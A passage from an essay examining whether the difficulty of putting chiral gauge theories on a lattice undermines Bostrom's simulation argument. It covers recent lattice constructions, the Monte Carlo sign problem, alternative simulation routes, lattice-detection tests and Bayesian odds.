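He does this for SU(5), a larger symmetry into which the three forces fit, and then restricts the result to the forces of the Standard Model. The construction covers any number of families of particles. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) credits Craig with a construction general enough to include the Standard Model and gives a variant that works for any chiral theory whose anomalies cancel. Witten puts only the force fields on the lattice. He fills in a smooth field between the lattice points and lets the fermions move through it in continuous space, so no doublers arise.

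A computer cannot store continuous fermions, but Witten answers that it needs only the number they contribute for each force field, which it can approximate as closely as one likes. To find the size of that number, it can use the square of the fermion operator. In one dimension, the lattice version of k² is (2 − 2 cos ka)/a², which is zero at k = 0 but 4/a² at k = π/a, so the doubler that used to be there is gone. The number's phase comes from an operator in one more dimension. A computer can find the eigenvalues of that operator's square in the same way, then use the original operator to determine the sign of each square root.

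Neither Craig nor Witten constructs the Higgs field's part of the theory. Hsu (2026) adds it to a version much like Witten's in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions*. Under stated mathematical conditions, the results are finite and respect the symmetry of the forces exactly, for a fixed grid spacing and a finite volume.

If putting a theory on a lattice means giving exact rules for it at a finite spacing, premise 2 therefore also fails for the Standard Model. It is still an open question whether the results converge to the expected interacting theory as the spacing goes to zero. OpenAI has described its separate work on a chiral SU(5) theory as an existence proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model". A critic quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026) objects that this theory is not the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field and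 no account of how its symmetries break. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about such proofs in general in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They argue that a computer can settle whether a proof is valid, but physicists must still judge whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

### The cost of running it

In 2011, Tong distinguished between writing down a discrete version of the laws of physics and being able to simulate it. Only some of the new constructions do both. Witten shows that a computer could evaluate his version in principle, because a finite lattice has finitely many variables, each with a bounded range. He adds that known methods may be too slow to be practical.

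The usual method, Monte Carlo, picks configurations of the force field at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Chiral fermions make the weights complex, so they cannot be used as probabilities. One can sample by the size of the weights and average the phases afterwards, but this leads to the sign problem, in which contributions with different phases nearly cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that cancellation leaves nine tenths of the total for each small block of space and time, independently of the other blocks. For 100 blocks, about 3 parts in 100,000 survive. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting the remainder takes more than a billion samples. For 1,000 blocks, it takes more than 10⁹¹.

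This difficulty comes from one method, and other methods avoid it. Lootens and Singh used tensor networks, which store a compressed description of the quantum state instead of sampling weights. Tensor networks work best in one dimension, where distant parts of a system usually share little entanglement. In three dimensions the description tends to become far larger.

A quantum computer could hold the quantum state directly and move it forward in time, again without sampling. For a lattice theory with local interactions, the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the volume and the time simulated, although preparing the starting state may be hard. The machine would need a finite number of states at each point, which Lootens and Singh have supplied for one dimension. It would also need a Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a state changes in ordinary time.

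Craig and Witten work in imaginary time. Turning such a theory into one with ordinary time and no negative probabilities requires a property called reflection positivity. Craig leaves this property to future work. Hsu proves it for a modified version of his own theory in which the Higgs field does not act on the fermions. Thorngren and colleagues work with Hamiltonians from the start, but in three dimensions their method so far covers only hypercharge.

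## Would the lack of a lattice version show that we are not simulated?

Suppose Tong's second premise were true, and nobody could ever put a chiral gauge theory on a lattice. His conclusion would still depend on the third premise, that a computer simulation of our world would have to run a lattice version of its known laws. Simulators might avoid this by faking the results of experiments, computing the laws without a lattice, running different laws that give rise to ours, or using machines that our physics does not allow. Some of these options would weaken Bostrom's simulation argument more than others.

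### Simulating experience instead of physics

Bostrom told The Independent that his argument depends on simulating what human beings perceive, not on simulating the universe completely at the level of fundamental physics. He had held this position since *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which called a simulation of the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. An ancestor simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. Its computer would keep track of what everyone believes, so it could fill in the detail when someone was about to look through an electron microscope. If an error occurred, the simulators could edit the brains of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation. Bostrom makes an exception for devices whose unseen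 small parts produce results that people can check. The main example is computers, which the simulation might have to model down to their individual logic elements.

Most of the computation then goes into simulating brains. Bostrom estimates that the whole mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, though the product is about ten times larger than he states. He takes 10⁴² operations per second as a rough figure for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Such a machine could do even the corrected number of operations in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

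On this account, Wu's experiment is easy to simulate, because a random-number generator with the right bias can reproduce her lopsided electron counts without any field theory.

David Berman, a theoretical physicist at Queen Mary University, doubts that anyone could simulate nature piece by piece. He told The Independent that "nature seems to know about everything". Astronomers have watched the same supernova explode four times in four places in the sky, because gravity bent its light along different routes. A simulator who invents what each telescope records has to make all four images agree.

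That case looks manageable, since storing one supernova and four delays would be enough. The task is harder when nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2021) points to climate models, which cannot resolve distances below about ten kilometres. Smaller processes still affect the large-scale climate, so modellers must replace them with suitable approximations, and they get these roughly right only because they can check them against observations. She asks what code could recognise conscious beings and their intentions, then supply the missing detail without ever producing a visible inconsistency.

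Ancestor simulators only have to produce weather that nobody inside the simulation finds odd, which is easier than predicting the real weather. But the details they invent must stay consistent with one another. The ash in an ice core drilled today, for example, has to match an eruption that somebody described centuries ago. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that superintelligent AI would invent details as required and fix any inconsistencies, but he does not explain how. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza has argued that once simulated people shared the results of experiments, the computation required would soon approach that of simulating a planet. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a defence of Bostrom, objects that Vazza asserts this escalation without showing it. Bostrom's side has therefore not given an algorithm, but Tong's third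 premise needs a proof that none exists. Bostrom's critics have no such proof, and the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem cannot provide one because it is about fields on a grid.

### Computing without a lattice

Paul Ginsparg, who proposed the modified chirality condition with Wilson in 1982, told The Independent that any notion of discretisation is "far too naive to exclude or confirm simulation" by an advanced civilisation. This objection applies equally to people who hope to confirm the hypothesis by finding a grid. Aaronson thinks that if lattice methods failed for the Standard Model, we would learn little about whether other computational methods could succeed.

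Strassler (2013) explains in *Quantum Field Theory, String Theory, and Predictions (Part 6)* that physicists already use successive approximation for the weak force, and that it generally works for any force that is weak enough. In electromagnetism, for example, the crudest calculation of one measure of the electron's magnetism gives exactly 1. The first correction, which is the strength of the force (about 1/137) divided by 2π, raises the answer to 1.0011614, within two parts in a million of the measured value, 1.0011597. Physicists also routinely use such calculations to generate imaginary particle collisions, which they compare with real ones. A simulator could generate collisions this way whenever someone switched on a detector.

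Tong could fairly answer that an approximation does not define the theory. In most quantum field theories, the corrections shrink at first but eventually grow, so beyond some point extra terms make the answer worse. The series also misses some processes altogether, such as the weak force changing the total number of quarks through an anomaly. This process is far too rare for anyone to expect to see it today, but it may have been common in the hot early universe. Successive approximation therefore can't supply complete laws for simulating a universe from its beginning. It may still be enough for simulators who start with human history and only need to match experiments as precisely as people inside the simulation can measure.

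A lattice calculation may also be the wrong kind of computation for simulating a world. Moshe, a commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that physicists run many separate simulations of the strong force, none of which looks like nature, and get the physical answer afterwards by averaging over them. No single run is a world that anyone could live in. Aaronson replied that people dispute what kind of simulation would bring something into existence, and that the averaging might just be an "implementation detail". If Moshe is right, even a perfect lattice version of the Standard Model, run this way, would not produce a simulated world.

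### Different laws underneath

The Standard Model is an effective theory, which means it is accurate up to some energy but may not hold above it. It also leaves out gravity. Simulators might therefore run quite different rules, from which the Standard Model emerges as an approximation.

Those rules might even be easier to compute. The physics of black holes suggests that a bounded region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, puts the limit at perhaps 10⁶⁹ qubits (units of quantum information) per square metre of the region's surface, and at about 10¹²² qubits for the observable universe. Describing a field in continuous space would take infinitely many qubits. If the limit is right, the smooth fields of the Standard Model describe something finite, which a quantum computer could in principle simulate.

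In his magazine article, Tong replies in advance that chirality is "a core feature" of the Standard Model, not a bug that a deeper theory might remove. He is right that any deeper theory must include chirality, because Wu and her successors measured it. But a theory can produce chirality without being a lattice version of the Standard Model. Tong gave an example himself in his conversation with Carroll on Preposterous Universe. He expects that gravity somehow smears out very short distances and so removes the infinities of quantum field theory. In string theory, he added, chiral fermions appear when the extra dimensions of space come to sharp points. The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem does not settle whether a computer could run string theory, which remains an open question.

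### Simulators outside our physics

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the physics of the universe containing the computer may or may not resemble ours. Aaronson takes this possibility further by separating three questions:

1. Can known methods simulate known physics on a computer?
2. Can a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes?
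3. Is someone in a larger universe running ours as a simulation?

He finds that none of these substantially implies another. Unknown methods may work where known ones fail, and the final theory of physics may be easier or harder to simulate than the present one. Even if a Turing machine could simulate all of physics, it would not follow that anybody is doing so, just as spacetime can be curved without a larger flat space for it to curve in. If no Turing machine could simulate our physics, the simulators might still have more powerful machines. These might solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will ever stop, something no Turing machine can do.

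Simulators may not need exotic methods. In 2017 some news outlets reported a proof that we are not living in a simulation, after the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin studied the limits of Monte Carlo methods for certain quantum systems. Bostrom answers that simulators could use quantum computers. Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, adds that even a classical computer could spend a trillion years on one second of our time without anyone inside noticing.

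If the simulators can have any laws and any machines, no discovery in physics can count against the simulation hypothesis, and it predicts nothing about what physicists will find. Aaronson complained in 2017 that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable, not that anyone had falsified it.

Supposing that the simulators have different physics answers Tong, but it also gives up much of the argument that made the simulation hypothesis seem likely. Bostrom's case that civilisations could run vast numbers of ancestor simulations depends on what computers can do under our laws. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, points out that our descendants' computers must fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate will presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, whoever simulates everything we see must live in a larger universe, and so cannot be our descendants. Bostrom allows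 for simulators very unlike us, but says that his method is more solid for ancestor simulations and that it is unclear how to estimate the probability of the alternatives. Simulating only experience avoids this problem, because our descendants could do it, if anyone can, under the laws we know.

### Hossenfelder's demand

Tong's objection is more persuasive as a demand for an explanation than as a disproof. Hossenfelder (2017) complained that the simulation hypothesis is a bold claim about the laws of nature, made without regard to what physicists know about them. In 2021 she argued more specifically that Bostrom assumes, perhaps without meaning to, that a programmer could reproduce all our observations with some algorithm other than the laws that physicists have confirmed. She said that nobody knows how to get both the Standard Model and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity,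 out of an algorithm. In a comment on Aaronson's 2017 post, she wrote that people who assert that we live in a simulation should first show how to solve these problems, and explained that she was not claiming it was impossible.

Chirality is one of the things such an algorithm must get right. This version of the objection doesn't need Tong's third premise, and it fits his complaint that advocates of the hypothesis never mention the issue.

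Hossenfelder's demand is fair to make of Elon Musk, who put the odds that we are not simulated at one in billions. It has less force against Bostrom's three-way claim, which leaves open whether we are simulated. But he does assert that a mature civilisation could run convincing simulations, so he should give some account of how. Aaronson asks anyone who thinks that no computer could simulate the observable universe, even in principle, to say whether nature can solve problems that Turing machines can't. Until someone meets Hossenfelder's demand in full, the simulation hypothesis lacks support, but she grants that this does not make it wrong.

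### Looking for the grid

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage accept something close to Tong's third premise but draw the opposite lesson. They suppose that the simulators use a cubic lattice, as physicists do when simulating the strong force, and that someone will eventually find a way to simulate chiral gauge theories and quantum gravity. They then ask what traces the lattice would leave.

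One trace of a grid would be that a particle's energy depends on its direction. On the simplest cubic grid, with spacing a, a massless particle with momentum 1/a has an energy of about 0.959/a along an axis of the cubes and 0.986/a along their long diagonal. In continuous space its energy would be 1/a in every direction. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference between the two directions, relative to the energy, is about ten thousand times smaller, so only extremely energetic particles could reveal a fine grid.

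Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles observed, and their numbers fall steeply at energies around 10¹¹ GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass. Physicists usually attribute the fall to collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang. A lattice with spacing a would also cap particle energies at around 1/a, so a coarse grid would have cut the cosmic rays off at a lower energy. Beane and colleagues conclude from this that the spacing is at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres, a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the lattice caused the fall, the most energetic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

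Davoudi told Scientific American in 2020 that telescopes had detected no such departure from rotational symmetry. She added that even a positive result would not prove that we are simulated, since an unsimulated world might have a lattice too. Bostrom thinks the test targets the wrong simulators, because a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing power. The test can still rule out coarse cubic grids, whereas Tong's second premise, if it were true, would have let Wu's 1956 cobalt experiment rule out every lattice without any cosmic-ray data.

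### The effect on Bostrom's three propositions

Bostrom uses three quantities to calculate what fraction of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. P is the share of civilisations that reach technological maturity, I is the share of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The simulated fraction is PIN/(PIN + 1). If P and I are both 1% and N is a million, PIN is 100 and about 99% of these people are simulated. If N is only a thousand, about 9% are.

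Tong's objection is about whether anyone can run such simulations, so it affects N. If nobody can, N is zero and no civilisation ever becomes able to run ancestor simulations, which makes the first of Bostrom's propositions true in the form given at the start. If chirality only makes the simulations need more computing power, fewer civilisations may choose to run them, which makes the second proposition more likely. In both cases, at least one of the three propositions is still true, and the objection at most makes the first two more probable and the third less so. Birch, in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, shows what this means for a person's beliefs. Someone who gives the first two propositions a combined probability of 0.7 should give the simulation hypothesis a probability of at least about 0.3. If Tong persuaded that person to raise the 0.7 to 0.8, the minimum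 would fall to about 0.2.

Chirality might also matter as evidence about which group we belong to. Bostrom's advice to bet on being simulated applies only if we have no information that makes our experiences more typical of simulated people or of originals. Suppose that a share q of simulated observers live in lattice worlds without chirality, and that all other observers, including every unsimulated one, see chirality. A simulated observer then sees it with probability 1 − q and an unsimulated one with probability 1. By Bayes' theorem, seeing it multiplies the odds of being simulated by 1 − q. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

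| Odds of being simulated, before | After, if q = 0.1 | After, if q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 (47%) | 0.01 to 1 (1%) |
| 1,000 to 1 | 900 to 1 (99.9%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |

The first row is close to the nearly even odds that the astronomer David Kipping calculated in 2020. Bostrom objected that Kipping's starting assumptions were arbitrary and that dividing up the possibilities differently would give different results. The second row is for someone who already accepts the third proposition and thinks that simulated people outnumber the originals a thousand to one. Even with q at 0.99, that person should bet on being simulated.

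Tong's second and third premises make q equal to 1, which reduces the odds that we are simulated to zero, whatever they were before. But for ancestor simulations, q is probably small. Simulators who want to recreate their own history would make cobalt decay as their records describe, whether they computed the decay or faked it. q would be large only if most simulators built their worlds up from physics on a grid and accepted whatever particles came out.

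The example also assumes that every unsimulated observer sees chirality, which favours Tong's objection. If some original worlds have laws that look the same in a mirror, and only half of unsimulated observers see chirality, the multiplier becomes (1 − q)/0.5. If q is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8, and Wu's discovery would make it more likely that we are simulated.
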